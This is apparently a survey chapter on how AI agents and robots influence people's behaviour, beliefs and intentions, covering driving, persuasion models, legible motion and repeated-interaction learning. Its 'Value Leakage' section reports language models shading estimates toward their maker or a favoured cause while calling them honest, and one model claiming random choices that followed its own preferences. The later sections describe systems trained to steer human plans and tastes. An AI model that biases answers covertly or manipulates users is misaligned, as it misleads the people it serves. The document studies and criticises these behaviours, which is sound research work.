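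A self-driving car that only observes the driver behind it may obscure what it is trying to learn about that driver. Wang, Lyu and Dolan (2023), in *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents*, simulated a driver who wanted to travel at 25 metres per second but was stuck behind a self-driving car. After 50 seconds of passive observation, the car estimated the driver's desired speed at 19.86 metres per second, roughly the car's own speed. With periods of active probing, the estimate was 23.56. The car could then use this estimate to influence fast drivers, slowing down to block them where they had room to change lanes.

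Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, look for the situations in which a person's next move would be most telling. They give the robot a list of possible goals and, for each goal $g$, a bank of policies that someone pursuing it might follow. Averaging over the bank gives $q_g$, the probability of each next action in state $s$ after history $h$ if $g$ is the goal. The robot then takes every pair of goals and adds up how much they disagree about that action:

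$$M(s,h) = \sum_{\text{pairs } g,\,g'} D(q_g,\, q_{g'})$$

$D$ is any symmetric measure of the difference between two distributions. A state is a critical decision point if $M$ exceeds a chosen threshold. Someone fetching vegetables could be making a salad or a stew, and the likely next step is much the same for either goal. Once everything is on the counter, the kale goes into the bowl for a salad or into the pan for a stew, so the likely next steps are completely different.

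To reach such states, the robot builds a tree of its own possible actions and the person's likely replies, and scores each end point by a weighted sum of a task cost and an informativeness cost. It takes the first action on the lowest-cost path, watches what the person does, updates its belief and plans again. In the kitchen, this mostly means doing jobs that many recipes share, such as collecting water or fetching a spoon. The robot influences the person by using up these uninformative options, which leaves them with steps that only some recipes need.

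The kitchen task had 30 recipes, averaging 18.7 steps, and the person and robot took turns. In simulation, the pair needed an average of 0.70 extra steps when critical decision points were calculated with the history, and 9.46 when they were calculated without it. They needed 7.02 with a version of the 2016 information-gathering method and 11.0 with a method that acts on its current belief about the recipe. Ghose and colleagues argue that the information-gathering method settles on a recipe too readily. A real robot using that method wrongly fetched an onion for a kale and tomato smoothie.

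The other task is hide-and-seek, in which the hider follows a secret route and dodges whenever the seeker comes into view. A seeker that only chases keeps triggering the dodge, so it never learns the route. The planning seeker shows itself briefly to drive the hider towards a critical decision point, then moves out of sight and watches which way the hider goes. On real robots, in five trials for each of six routes, it caught the hider in 27 ± 3 timesteps. Random exploration took 39 timesteps longer, and chasing took 24 longer.

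It isn't clear how much of this would hold for ordinary people. The simulated cooks followed the same recipe scripts that generated the training data for the robot's goal predictor. In the physical trials, the cook and the hider were researchers, and the hider kept to a route from the policy bank. Ghose and colleagues assume that people act rationally, make no mistakes and don't change goals partway through. A hider who knew what the robot was trying to do could take a misleading turn exactly where it was watching.

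### Making effort seem worthwhile

People sometimes fail to do what their own goals require because the effort comes now and the benefit much later. *Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks* (Nofshin, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) models this with a patient doing exercises for an injured shoulder. The patient plans correctly, but either gives distant rewards very little weight, represented by a low discount factor $\gamma$, or feels a heavy burden, $r_b$, from each session. At each step an AI system can raise $\gamma$, reduce the burden or do nothing. An app might raise $\gamma$ by guiding the patient to imagine a future event as though it were happening now, and reduce the burden with a badge or another small reward.

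Progress in the model is a chain of states leading to a healed shoulder, worth $r_g$. If every session moves the patient one state forward, the value of carrying on with $k$ sessions left is

$$V(k) = \gamma^k r_g + r_b\,\frac{1-\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}$$

Suppose that recovery is worth 10, each session costs 1, $\gamma$ is 0.5 and giving up is worth nothing. With two sessions left, carrying on is worth 1.0, so the patient needs no help. With three left, it is worth −0.5, so the patient stops. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.6 would make carrying on worth 0.2, and halving the burden would make it worth about 0.4, so either change would keep the patient going. With four sessions left, neither change is enough. The best time to intervene is therefore with three sessions left, and intervening at other times wastes effort.

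The full model allows for setbacks and dropping out, and different patients need very different schedules of help. In an example from Nofshin and colleagues, the system should help a very impatient person with a heavy burden only at the last step before recovery. If the same person had a light burden, the system should help early on and not at the last step. A simple model is important because an app may get only tens or hundreds of interactions with someone before they lose interest.

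The goal of a healed shoulder stays the same, and the model assumes that each change to $\gamma$ or $r_b$ wears off by the next step. A lasting change in how someone weighs the future would be closer to changing what they want. In the model, a patient's settings are "maladapted" if they don't lead to the stated goal. The system earns reward when the patient recovers and loses it when they quit or when it intervenes, but the pain of the sessions doesn't count against it. Some patients who stop because the exercises hurt too much have presumably judged their own interests correctly, and this system would still try to keep them going.

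### Where planning through a response fails

All of these methods depend on the model of how the person will respond. Suppose the driver in the speed example is looking at a phone and stays at 30. The car has still moved 0.58 into the lane, in front of a driver who has not seen it, and its score is −9.33, worse than if it had done nothing. Sadigh tried to find such cases in advance by searching for actions a driver might take, within a set distance of the learned model, that would end in a collision. Some errors in a model are harmless. Nofshin and colleagues treat two models of a person as equivalent if they lead the AI system to the same interventions. But an error about whether somebody will brake at all can lead the system to the wrong intervention.

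Planning can also fail because the person is thinking about the car. If the driver is going to hold 30 whatever happens, the car's best choice is $m = 0$, since intruding gains it nothing. If both choose at once, a speed of 30 and no intrusion is the only pair of choices that neither would gain by changing alone. The car's advantage therefore comes entirely from moving first and having the driver treat its position as settled. Sadigh later described the method as a leader–follower game, but people don't have to follow. Once the car is in the lane, though, holding 30 is worse for the driver than yielding, with a penalty of 33.3 instead of 16.6. Sadigh accepts that the model would not work well in adversarial situations. Drivers learned to pass Sagheb's car after repeated encounters, which suggests that ordinary traffic can become somewhat adversarial too.

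Even when the prediction is right, the driver may be worse off. In the example, the car gains 8.65 and the driver loses 16.6, so the driver loses more than the car gains if the two are measured on the same scale. The car's reward has no term for the driver's loss, so the planner does not account for it. Probing is also risky because distracted drivers, who are the most important to identify, are the least able to react. Sadigh reports that the car's ordinary reward did not always keep these experiments safe, and that the car sometimes came dangerously close to the other vehicle or even hit it.

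Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, make the planner pay for the inconvenience it causes. To the car's own cost they add

$$\lambda_c \max\{0,\; C_H - C_H^{alt}\}$$

where $C_H$ is the driver's cost under the car's plan, $C_H^{alt}$ is what it would have been in some alternative and $\lambda_c$ sets how much courtesy counts. The car gets no bonus for making the driver better off than in the alternative. In the speed example $C_H$ is $50m^2$ and the alternative cost is zero, so the best intrusion becomes $30/(52 + 100\lambda_c)$. With $\lambda_c = 1$ the car moves only 0.20 into the lane and the driver slows to 29.0. In the simulations by Sun and colleagues, more courteous cars left larger gaps when merging, and merged behind a driver who was going fast enough. The courtesy term also helped to predict how human drivers behaved in recorded traffic.

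How courteously a self-driving car behaves depends on the alternative used to measure a driver's inconvenience. Sun and colleagues consider a driver turning right as a self-driving car approaches from the left. If the alternative is an empty road, or a car that does everything it can to help, the courteous car slows down and lets the driver go. If the alternative is the car keeping its speed, the driver would have had to wait anyway, so the planner counts no inconvenience and the car goes first. The planner also calculates $C_H$ from its own model of the driver. If that model underestimates how much the driver minds braking hard, the car will cut in and the planner will calculate very little discourtesy.

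## Changing what a person believes

The merging car changed the situation the driver had to respond to. An agent can also leave the situation alone and change what a person knows about it, without saying anything false. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with a prosecutor who chooses which investigation to run but must truthfully report its full result to the judge.

### An investigation designed to convict

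The judge starts out believing that a defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. A just verdict is worth 1 to the judge and an unjust one 0, so the judge convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5 (Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the judge convicts when it is exactly 0.5). The prosecutor gains 1 from a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge acquits everybody if there is no investigation, and convicts 30% of defendants if the investigation always finds the truth.

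The prosecutor does best with a less accurate test, which always flags the guilty and flags the innocent with probability 3/7. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a flagged defendant is guilty is

$$P(\text{guilty} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{0.3 \times 1}{0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 3/7} = \frac{0.3}{0.6} = 0.5$$

Of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. The test flags all 30 of them and 30 of the 70 who are innocent, and the judge convicts all 60. The judge knows how the test works and that the prosecutor chose it to get convictions, and correctly updates their beliefs.

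Correct updating only requires the judge's beliefs after the test to average out to the belief before it. Here they do, since $0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.3$. The prosecutor can choose how the beliefs spread around that average. A judge who thinks guilt 30% likely acquits, and so does a judge who is certain of innocence, so the prosecutor loses nothing by clearing 40 defendants completely. That allows the judge's belief in the guilt of each of the other 60 to be exactly 50%, the threshold for conviction. The prosecutor can't get more than 60 convictions, because then fewer than half of those convicted would be guilty, and the judge would refuse to convict.

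The judge gains nothing from the prosecutor's test. With it, the verdict is right for the 40 people acquitted and for 30 of the 60 convicted, or 70 cases in 100. Acquitting everybody without any evidence would also be right in 70.

The trick works only because the judge must choose between two actions. If the judge instead set a sentence in proportion to the probability of guilt, and the prosecutor wanted long sentences, every test would produce the same average sentence, so the prosecutor would gain nothing by choosing one over another. Choosing what someone learns is therefore most useful for influencing decisions with a threshold, such as whether to buy something or, in a case discussed later, whether to approve an AI system's work.

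### When nothing ties the message to the facts

Now suppose there is no test. The prosecutor knows whether the defendant is guilty and tells the judge either "guilty" or "innocent." A prosecutor who wants a conviction in every case will say "guilty" in every case, so the judge learns nothing and acquits everyone. Economists call this kind of communication cheap talk, because a false message is no harder or riskier to send than a true one.

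Cheap talk can still carry some information if the two parties' interests partly overlap. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, found that a better-informed sender then reports, in effect, only which of several ranges the truth lies in. Suppose a travel assistant knows a hotel's quality, $q$, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The traveller wants to spend $q$, but the assistant earns commission and does best if they spend $q + 0.1$. If the traveller believed exact figures, the assistant would inflate them, so the traveller doesn't believe them. The most informative arrangement that works has two messages. After "below 0.3" the traveller spends 0.15, and after "above 0.3" they spend 0.65. At $q = 0.3$ the assistant wants them to spend 0.4, which is halfway between those amounts, so either message suits it equally well. It prefers the first message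 when quality is lower and the second when quality is higher, so it has no reason to misreport. If it wanted the traveller to spend an extra 0.25 or more, they could learn nothing from its messages.

The prosecutor with a test does better because they can commit in advance. In the usual version of Bayesian persuasion, the sender can commit to any rule linking messages to the facts (Kamenica 2019). The results are the same if the sender publicly chooses how much to find out and then decides which verifiable findings to reveal. Kamenica and Gentzkow give the example of a clinical trial, whose design researchers must register before enrolling anyone.

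*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* covers the cases in between. In its example, a central bank publishes either its official report or whatever a policymaker wants, and the firm reading it can't tell which. Suppose the judge likewise receives the genuine test result 80% of the time and an automatic "guilty" otherwise. The prosecutor can still get 60 convictions by making the genuine test stricter, so that it flags only 2/7 of the innocent. But if the result is genuine less than 4/7 of the time, even a perfect test won't persuade the judge to convict, because too many of the "guilty" reports are automatic. A sender who wants to persuade therefore has a reason to be mostly trustworthy.

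### Movement as a message

When a robot can't use words, a person working alongside it has to judge what it is doing from how it moves. In 2013, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa distinguished predictable motion from legible motion. Predictable motion is what an observer would expect if they already knew the robot's goal. Legible motion lets an observer who doesn't know the goal work it out quickly. If two cups stand side by side, reaching straight for the right-hand one is predictable, but for most of the reach the observer can't tell which cup the robot is reaching for. Swinging the arm out to the right first is less efficient, but it shows the robot's goal sooner.

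The agent that guided people through its movements in the chase game by Nakahashi and Yamada makes use of this kind of inference. It assumes that people work backwards from its action $a$ in situation $o$ to its target $\theta$:

$$P(\theta \mid o, a) \propto P(\theta)\, P(a \mid o, \theta), \qquad P(a \mid o, \theta) = \frac{e^{\beta V_\theta(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta V_\theta(a')}}$$

$V_\theta(a)$ is how good the action $a$ is for someone pursuing the target $\theta$, and $\beta$ is how reliably the person expects the agent to pick good actions. Nakahashi and Yamada set $\beta$ to 5.

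Suppose an agent wants either an upper or a lower target, and a person initially thinks the two are equally likely. The middle path is worth 1 for both targets. The upper path is worth 0.8 to an agent seeking the upper target and 0.2 to one seeking the lower target, and the lower path is the reverse. An agent seeking either target would take the middle path 72% of the time, so taking it is predictable and leaves the person's belief at 50%. For an agent seeking the upper target, the upper path is worth 0.2 less than the middle path, but taking it raises the person's belief that the agent wants that target to 95%. The detour is worthwhile if it gets the person to change targets. Nakahashi and Yamada's maze had this layout, with a short middle path and detours on either side. Unlike their agent, earlier planners that used legible motion assumed that the person's own goal would stay the same.

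They compared it with the version that explicitly showed people the best target, and with a supportive agent that assumed people would never change their target and helped with whichever one they seemed to be pursuing. Each participant played five mazes with each agent, in random order, and answered four questions on a seven-point scale after each set. Three of the 100 participants failed the check tasks, leaving 97.

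People caught the best target significantly more often with implicit or explicit guidance than with the supportive agent, and the two kinds of guidance did not differ significantly. On the question about initiative, people rated the implicit agent significantly higher than the explicit one.

The second result calls for caution because it depends on one survey question. The explicit agent's display also showed more information, which Nakahashi and Yamada think made the agent harder to work with, and this may have affected people's sense of initiative too. People found it about equally easy to identify the target of all three agents, even the one that gave no guidance. Nakahashi and Yamada suggest people may not have realised that the guidance showed the agent's intention. The mazes were also very simple, with two targets and a few distinct paths, and hints would be harder to read in a busy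 kitchen.

### What kind of sender an AI assistant is

Bayesian persuasion is a better starting point than cheap talk for modeling a deployed assistant, with the chatbot's policy in place of the prosecutor's investigation. A chatbot's answer resembles cheap talk in that a false sentence is as easy to produce as a true one, and the user often can't check it. But the policy is fixed before the conversation starts, and the same policy answers millions of people. Outsiders can also question the system thousands of times and publish how its answers vary, which nobody can do with a human adviser.

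The model fits badly in one important respect, because the judge knows the test but most users don't know the policy. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the sender gains at least as much in their model as in any other communication game, but the proof requires a receiver who understands what the sender is doing. If the judge believed that the test flagged 3/7 of innocent people when in fact it flagged everybody, the judge would convict all 100 defendants. Users who trust an assistant more than it deserves are in a similar position. The trials described later address how far chatbots move people's beliefs.

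There is also a practical difficulty. In *Bayesian persuasion*, an economist's attempt to apply the model to persuasive AI, Tadepalli expects that listing the possible states of the world will be impossible in most cases. The list is short when the only states are guilt and innocence, but for someone asking whether to buy shares in Apple, it would have to cover iPhone sales, how long people spend on their Macs and much else.

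### Value leakage

One way to learn about an assistant's policy is to change a detail that shouldn't matter and see whether the answers change. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) did this with several leading language models in *Value Leakage*. They say value leakage occurs when a model's values influence its answer against the user's stated or implied wishes. By values they mean general preferences, such as favouring good causes or the company that made the model, which they infer from the model's behaviour or from what it says it prefers.

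In the most realistic test, a user is thinking of investing in an AI company, hoping it will be the first to build artificial general intelligence. The user asks how likely the AI bubble is to pop within five years, and a lower probability makes the investment look better. The researchers varied only the company (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, DeepSeek or xAI). They used three wordings and collected 1,000 answers for each combination of company and wording.

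Anthropic's Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic than they gave on average for the other five companies. The difference was 6.5 percentage points for Opus 4.7, 3.2 for Opus 4.8 and 2.3 for Opus 4.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 showed no bias towards OpenAI, and estimates from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro were about 1.2 points more pessimistic when the company was Google. Claude's reasoning often mentioned a conflict of interest, but hardly ever mentioned that the conflict had affected the estimate.

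The gap varies with the wording. For Opus 4.8 it ranges from 1.1 to 4.9 points, and for Opus 4.6 it almost disappears with one wording. If we treat the three wordings as a sample of the ways someone might ask, the sample size is only three, even though each wording has a thousand answers. On that basis, the gap is statistically significant for Opus 4.7 ($t = -7.3$, where the threshold is −4.3) but not for Opus 4.8 (−2.8) or Opus 4.6 (−2.1).

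It is also disputed whether the gap reflects loyalty to Anthropic. A commenter who reanalysed the data noted that Gemini gave its lowest estimates for Anthropic too, so the gap may partly reflect a view of the company that other models share. Treutlein replied that Gemini's reasoning openly weighed the circumstances of the company the user had named, which explains its bias towards or against Google but not Claude's bias towards Anthropic. In another test, the company appeared only as a tag on a tweet, and the question was whether any company would reach general intelligence using language models. Opus 4.7 still put the probability about 3.2 points higher when the tag was Anthropic. This makes simple loyalty more plausible, though the effects are modest and the questions have no known answer.

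In the test closest to the prosecutor's case, a user with an interesting job has been offered a better-paid but duller one. The user doesn't ask for an estimate, only for research papers on how much interesting work matters, with short summaries. Claude Fable 5 cited a 2001 paper, which argues that employees can reshape a job to make it more meaningful, in 50% of answers when the offer came from Anthropic and 15% when the user would be leaving Anthropic. Its summaries of that paper also favoured leaving more when the offer came from Anthropic, scoring 60 rather than 53 on a scale where 100 is a clear argument for taking the offer. Even if every summary were accurate, the user would come away with a different impression of the research depending on whether Anthropic was the new employer or the current one.

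The shifts were much larger when a good cause was at stake. The user asked for the most accurate possible estimate of a quantity, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the answer fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. The threshold was the model's own median answer without the bet, so a model unaffected by the bet would land on the good side half the time. Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro landed there about 90% of the time, and GPT-5.6 about 58%. In one case where the good cause needed an answer below 40 million, Opus 4.6 lowered its estimate in steps from 54 million to 36 million, describing both 48 million and 41 million as honest along the way. Alibaba's Qwen3.6 often wrote that it was aiming for the good cause.

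Some of this may be an attempt to please the user, who has more or less said which outcome they would like. Claude models also leaned, less strongly, towards letting the user rather than the user's friend pick the charity. An attempt to please doesn't explain the investment question, where the user hopes the bubble will last whichever company they name.

Betley and colleagues call the leakage covert if a user who took the model's statements at face value would believe the answer was unbiased. The same commenter objected that a model that denies the bias in its written reasoning could just as well be unable to detect it as be hiding it. Treutlein agreed, and said that the definition concerns whether the statements would mislead a user, not what the model intends. He conceded that the word "covert" may suggest intent, which he considers plausible to some degree but which the study doesn't show.

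The order of steps in the reasoning gives a little more evidence. *Counterfactual resampling to analyse model behaviour* cut Qwen3.5's reasoning off at different points and restarted it with the good and bad sides of the bet swapped. Which side the answer would fall on was mostly settled about 20% of the way through, before the model had written any estimate. Later calculations may therefore do little more than justify a number on that side, which could happen whether or not the model was trying to deceive.

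Intent looks more plausible in a test where the user asks the model to choose randomly between two leisure activities. GPT-5.5's choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the preferences it had stated separately. Giving it a clock to use as a source of random numbers lowered the correlation only to 0.53, because the model often read the clock before making up the rule for interpreting it. With a coin flip, which has an obvious rule, the correlation was 0.14. Models also sometimes told the user that a choice was random when their reasoning showed them picking the activity they preferred, which is hard to explain by a lack of self-knowledge.

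## Changing a person's intentions over repeated encounters

A self-driving car slows down for no obvious reason, so the driver behind it slows down too. The next time that driver meets the car, they immediately go round it. *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (Xie, Losey and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to show what a robot misses if it plans for one encounter at a time. The braking made the driver slow down, but it also changed how they intended to deal with the car afterwards. Planning around the driver's best response in the current encounter doesn't account for that change.

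### A hidden strategy that changes between encounters

Xie and colleagues sum up the other party's way of behaving in a hidden variable, $z$, which they call a latent strategy. It stays the same during an encounter and may change before the next one:

$$z^{i+1} \sim f(z^i, \tau^i)$$

Here $\tau^i$ is the robot's record of encounter $i$ (the states, its own actions and its rewards), and $f$ gives the probability of each new strategy. The robot partly controls $\tau^i$, so it can influence what the person does next time.

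Suppose a driver either follows the car or avoids it, and the car wants to slow the driver down before some roadworks. Braking hard in front of a driver who follows is worth 3, but the driver will avoid the car at the next encounter. Slowing gently is worth 2 and keeps the driver following. If the driver is avoiding the car, neither action is worth anything, but slowing gently makes them follow again at the next encounter. Starting with a driver who follows, a car that brakes hard whenever the driver is following and slows gently otherwise earns 3, 0, 3, 0 and so on, while one that always slows gently earns 2 every time. If each encounter counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before, these are worth $3/(1-\gamma^2)$ and $2/(1-\gamma)$. Always slowing gently is therefore better when $\gamma$ is above 0.5, but a car that considers only the current encounter will still brake hard in front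 of a driver who follows.

The robot never observes $z$, and nobody labels it. Xie and colleagues get round this by training two neural networks together. An encoder turns the record of the last encounter into a short list of numbers, which serves as the predicted strategy for the next one. From those numbers, a decoder has to predict the states and rewards that the robot will meet in that next encounter. If the encoder leaves out something important about the other party, the decoder predicts badly, and training corrects both. The robot's policy takes the predicted strategy as an input and aims for the most reward across all encounters:

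$$\max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \gamma^i\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} R(s_t, z^i)\right]$$

The robot learns to influence the other party because its later rewards depend on $z$, even though the objective has no explicit term for influence. The encoder can learn any numbers that predict the driver's behaviour, so they need not represent an intention in Bratman's sense. The driver might have a settled plan, a habit or just a belief that the car brakes erratically.

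The main test was air hockey between two robot arms. The striker always aimed away from the spot where the blocker had last made a block, and the blocker earned a bonus for blocks on the left. A standard learning method with no model of the striker learned to cover one half of the table and blocked 44% of the last 100 shots. The full method blocked 91% and drew 41% of shots to the left. The most it could have drawn there was 50%, because the striker never aimed at the same place twice in a row. Against a version of the method that considered only the current encounter, the striker shot evenly in all three directions.

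This is good evidence that a robot can learn to steer an opponent that follows a fixed rule, but much weaker evidence that it can steer people. The influencing policy had learned to block with the edges of its paddle, which failed when humans shot imperfectly, so Xie and colleagues used the version without influence for their human test. That version blocked 29 of 40 shots by one expert player, compared with 18 of 40 for the standard method. The result shows that the robot could predict a person who was also aiming away from the last block, but not that it could change what the person did.

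### Rewarding a partner's stability

Learning every strategy a partner might use, and how each leads to the next, takes a lot of data. Wang, Shih and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions*, proposed that the robot should instead get its partner to settle on one. They compare this to a volleyball player who steps back from a ball that falls between two teammates, so that the other knows to take it. The robot's reward becomes

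$$R_{total} = (1-\beta)\,R_{task} - \beta\, d(z^j, z^{j-1})$$

where $d$ measures how far the partner's strategy has moved since the last encounter and $\beta$ sets how much stability counts. In most of the tests, $d$ was simply 1 if the strategy had changed and 0 if it hadn't.

Wang and colleagues tried this on seven simulated tasks. In one, the robot drove a fast car that had to pass a slower one before a hazard in the middle lane. If the robot passed early enough on the left, the other driver moved right at the next encounter. Otherwise, the other driver tried to cut the robot off in whichever lane the robot had last used. Only the robot with the stability reward learned to avoid every collision. In another task, a speaker kept the same code for the robot's goals only if the robot made a detour to come near the speaker. The robot learned to make the detour, and did better than one that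 could see the speaker's strategy but had to cope with changes in it.

No people took part, and every simulated partner followed a rule that made stability possible. The reward also measures what makes learning easier for the robot, which may not suit the partner. For example, a person might do better to keep experimenting than to settle into a habit the robot can predict. When Wang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 1, the robot kept its partner stable and ignored the task.

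### Learning influence from recordings of people

In *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) trained an agent entirely on recordings of pairs of people playing a simplified version of *Overcooked*. In this video game, two players fetch ingredients, cook soup and deliver it. The first experiment used data from 25 games. In 20, both players had the usual aim of delivering soup. In the other five, one player also earned a small reward for moving ingredients onto counters, and the other player didn't know about this reward.

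The agent then had to play with people for a different reward. In one kitchen, soup was worth double if the human delivered it. The agent learned to put a plate on the counter near the human and leave to fetch more ingredients. In one game, the human then dropped the onion they were carrying and served the soup. Hong and colleagues checked that nobody in the recordings had passed a plate this way. But some players had picked up a plate by mistake and put it on a counter, and others had picked up a plate that happened to be nearby.

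The agent could combine these because its training method values each action with a version of Bellman's equation. Suppose that in one game somebody finds a plate beside them, serves the soup and earns 10. The agent learns that having a plate beside the partner is worth nearly 10. In another game, somebody puts a plate there for no good reason and earns nothing. The agent now values that action at nearly 10 too, because it leads to the same situation. An agent that only imitated people would put plates down about as often as they did. The method also lowers the agent's estimates for actions missing from the data, since the agent can't try them out.

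Ten people played with the trained agents, completing 30 games for each method in each kitchen. The agent scored higher than agents that imitated the recordings and one that had practised in a simulator against other programs.

In a second experiment, Hong and colleagues wanted the agent to change the person's strategy for the rest of a game. Soup made only with tomatoes now earned double. An encoder estimated the partner's current strategy from the last four states and could revise that estimate during the game. The agent learned to block a partner who was heading for the onions and to return to its own work once they turned to the tomatoes. The recordings for this experiment already contained attempts at influence, because one player knew about the bonus and the other knew only that they were missing some information. Only the first experiment, therefore, supports the finding that an agent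 can work out a new way to influence people.

The second agent probably succeeded by changing people's behaviour. All the methods earned about the same with a scripted partner who always fetched onions, but the agent that modelled strategy did best with real people. Hong and colleagues also report that pairs earned much more in the last 100 steps of a game than in the first 100, but I would expect some of that rise anyway, since the players have to cook their first soup before they can deliver any. We can't tell from the recorded play whether people had formed a new plan to use tomatoes or had just learned that the agent got in the way.

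### Influencing what a person learns

A person's plans also change as they learn how a robot works. *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* tested this with a robot arm that people steered by pointing a finger at a webcam. The researchers programmed the arm to drift in one direction, which people had to learn to correct. They first recorded 12 people learning to use the arm without help. The researchers then fitted a neural network to predict how a person's beliefs about the arm change. To infer those changes from the person's actions, they assumed that people act almost optimally given what they currently believe about the arm.

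Another 10 people used the arm both with and without teaching. In the teaching condition, the arm carried out an average of the person's command and its own. It exaggerated its drift at first so that people would notice it sooner. People's commands were significantly closer to the best ones with teaching than without ($F(1,19) = 12.943$, $p = 0.001$), but they did not report performing better ($p = 0.689$) or understanding the arm better ($p = 0.299$). They had only about three minutes in each condition, which may be too short to notice an improvement.

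A simulation in the same study comes closer to showing a robot change a person's intention. A simulated person wanted to put an object in one of three trays, without noticing that only one had room. The robot earned reward for getting the object into that tray and lost reward for overriding the person. It intervened strongly at first, which led the person to switch to the right tray, and then needed to do very little. A robot that assumed the person's goal was fixed kept opposing them and eventually gave up. Changing the person's mind let the first robot finish the task with the least loss of reward. The simulation assumed that the robot was right about the trays.

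### Leading and following

In a team, a person's strategy includes whether they take the lead. *Fairness and Efficiency in Human-Agent Teams* (2025) defines a leader as someone who starts or guides what the team does, a follower as someone who responds to other people's initiatives or instructions, and a peer as someone with equal authority. Li, Kwon and Sadigh (2021) studied robots that influence who leads and who follows. Sagheb and colleagues group this work with the hidden-strategy models because the person's role shifts in response to what the robot does.

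*Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (2025) defines two of these roles mathematically. A follower chooses the action whose worst outcome is least bad. A leader assumes that the other party is a follower and chooses the best reply. Suppose two cars meet at a merge, and each scores 2 for going first, −1 for letting the other go first, −2 if both wait, and −10 if they crash. The worst possible score is −10 for going and −2 for yielding, so a follower yields. A leader expects this and goes. Two followers will both wait, and two leaders will crash. A robot therefore has to work out which role the person is playing, and keep checking, because the person may switch roles.

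### When people adapt

People often do change roles after a robot has pushed in a few times, as Sagheb's drivers did when they learned to pass the car. Xie's model wouldn't fully capture this. It lets the strategy change, but the rule $f$ that governs the change stays the same. Sagheb and colleagues add a second hidden variable, $\phi$, for the rule itself:

$$z^{t+1} = g_s(s^t, a_R^t, a_H^t, z^t, \phi^t), \qquad \phi^{t+1} = g_l(s^t, a_R^t, a_H^t, \phi^t)$$

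Here $a_R$ and $a_H$ are the robot's and the person's actions. A driver might start with the rule "slow down if the car merges" and later switch to "speed up if it tries to merge". The function $g_s$ describes how the driver reacts under the current rule, and $g_l$ describes how the rule changes. The robot can't observe $z$ or $\phi$, so it keeps a probability for each possible value and uses those probabilities to plan. Best-response planning and Xie's method are both special cases that leave out $g_l$.

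Twenty drivers then met three versions of the car, 30 times each on a highway and at an intersection. One used a fixed model of the driver, one added random noise to that car's actions, and one used the new model. At the start, all three slowed people down or got them to yield. By the end, only the car with the new model still did, and drivers made significantly less progress alongside it than alongside either of the others. So influence doesn't have to fade as people adapt, because a robot can model the adaptation too. But the encounters were back to back, and a driver who had a week to think, or to talk to other drivers, might respond in ways this model doesn't include.

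A robot can also keep its influence by being hard to predict. In *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Mun and colleagues, 2022), 11 people walked back and forth across a room while a drone crossed their path. One drone always gave way at the same distance. The other earned extra reward for keeping people unsure whether it cared about avoiding collisions, and in practice it switched at random between giving way early and late. Over 25 encounters with each, the unpredictable drone spent significantly less time backing away from people. The predictable drone backed away more in its last eight encounters than in its first eight, but not significantly ($p = 0.09$), so this experiment is only weak evidence that a predictable robot's influence fades.

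The unpredictable drone's motion is the opposite of legible motion, which helps people predict what a robot will do. Sagheb, Mun and colleagues acknowledge that such a robot may mislead people. It succeeds because people can't tell whether it will stop for them, which seems a poor way for a robot to behave around people.

Two related projects train a robot to adapt to partners whose rules for responding to it change. *RILI* (2022) compared its method with that of Wang and colleagues in a user study, and its robot earned higher rewards with all three groups of participants. But the researchers had assigned each group a way of responding, because they worried that everyone would otherwise behave alike. *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans* (2022) describes the robot's aim as choosing actions that "exploit the human's latent dynamics", despite the term "Co-Adapt" in its title.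 In these methods the robot and the human adapt to each other, but the desired outcome is defined only by the robot's reward.

### What language models add

These robots had to infer a person's strategy from positions and movements. An assistant built on a language model can get much of the same information in words, because users tell it their plans or it can ask. If it remembers earlier conversations, it can also bring up a plan the user made last week. The *Overcooked* agent had to stand in front of the onions to change its partner's strategy, but an assistant can suggest a new plan outright.

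The period over which such an assistant is rewarded partly determines how much it would learn to steer people's plans. The basic method of training on human feedback scores each reply separately, which resembles the version of Xie's robot that considered only the current encounter. Rewarding an assistant when users come back next month would resemble the full version, and the assistant could then gain by changing what users intend to do in the meantime.

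There is still little direct evidence on how repeated encounters with AI change a person's intentions. Moghaddam and Alipour (2026), in *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, reviewed 50 works and found that only seven showed people and AI adapting to each other. These seven include agents that learn users' preferences from their edits across sessions, and AI mediators that gradually move groups towards common ground. Only 11 of the 50 works followed people beyond a single episode, so most could not have shown influence building up or fading.

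## Changing what a person wants, and why training rewards it

Suppose a video service recommends one video to a viewer in each of four periods, and the viewer scores each recommendation. If the service leaves the viewer's taste alone, every recommendation scores 6, for a total of 24. It could instead recommend a kind of video that the viewer doesn't much like yet. The first one scores 4 but changes the viewer's taste, so the next three of that kind score 9 each, for a total of 31. By the old taste, those three would score only 1 each, and the total for all four would be 7.

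Training the service to earn high scores across all four periods favours the policy worth 31, even if the designer never mentions taste, because each score depends on the viewer's taste at the time. The robots in the previous section learned to influence their partners' strategies for much the same reason, but here the influence also changes the standard by which the person judges the system.

### Finding the incentive in a diagram

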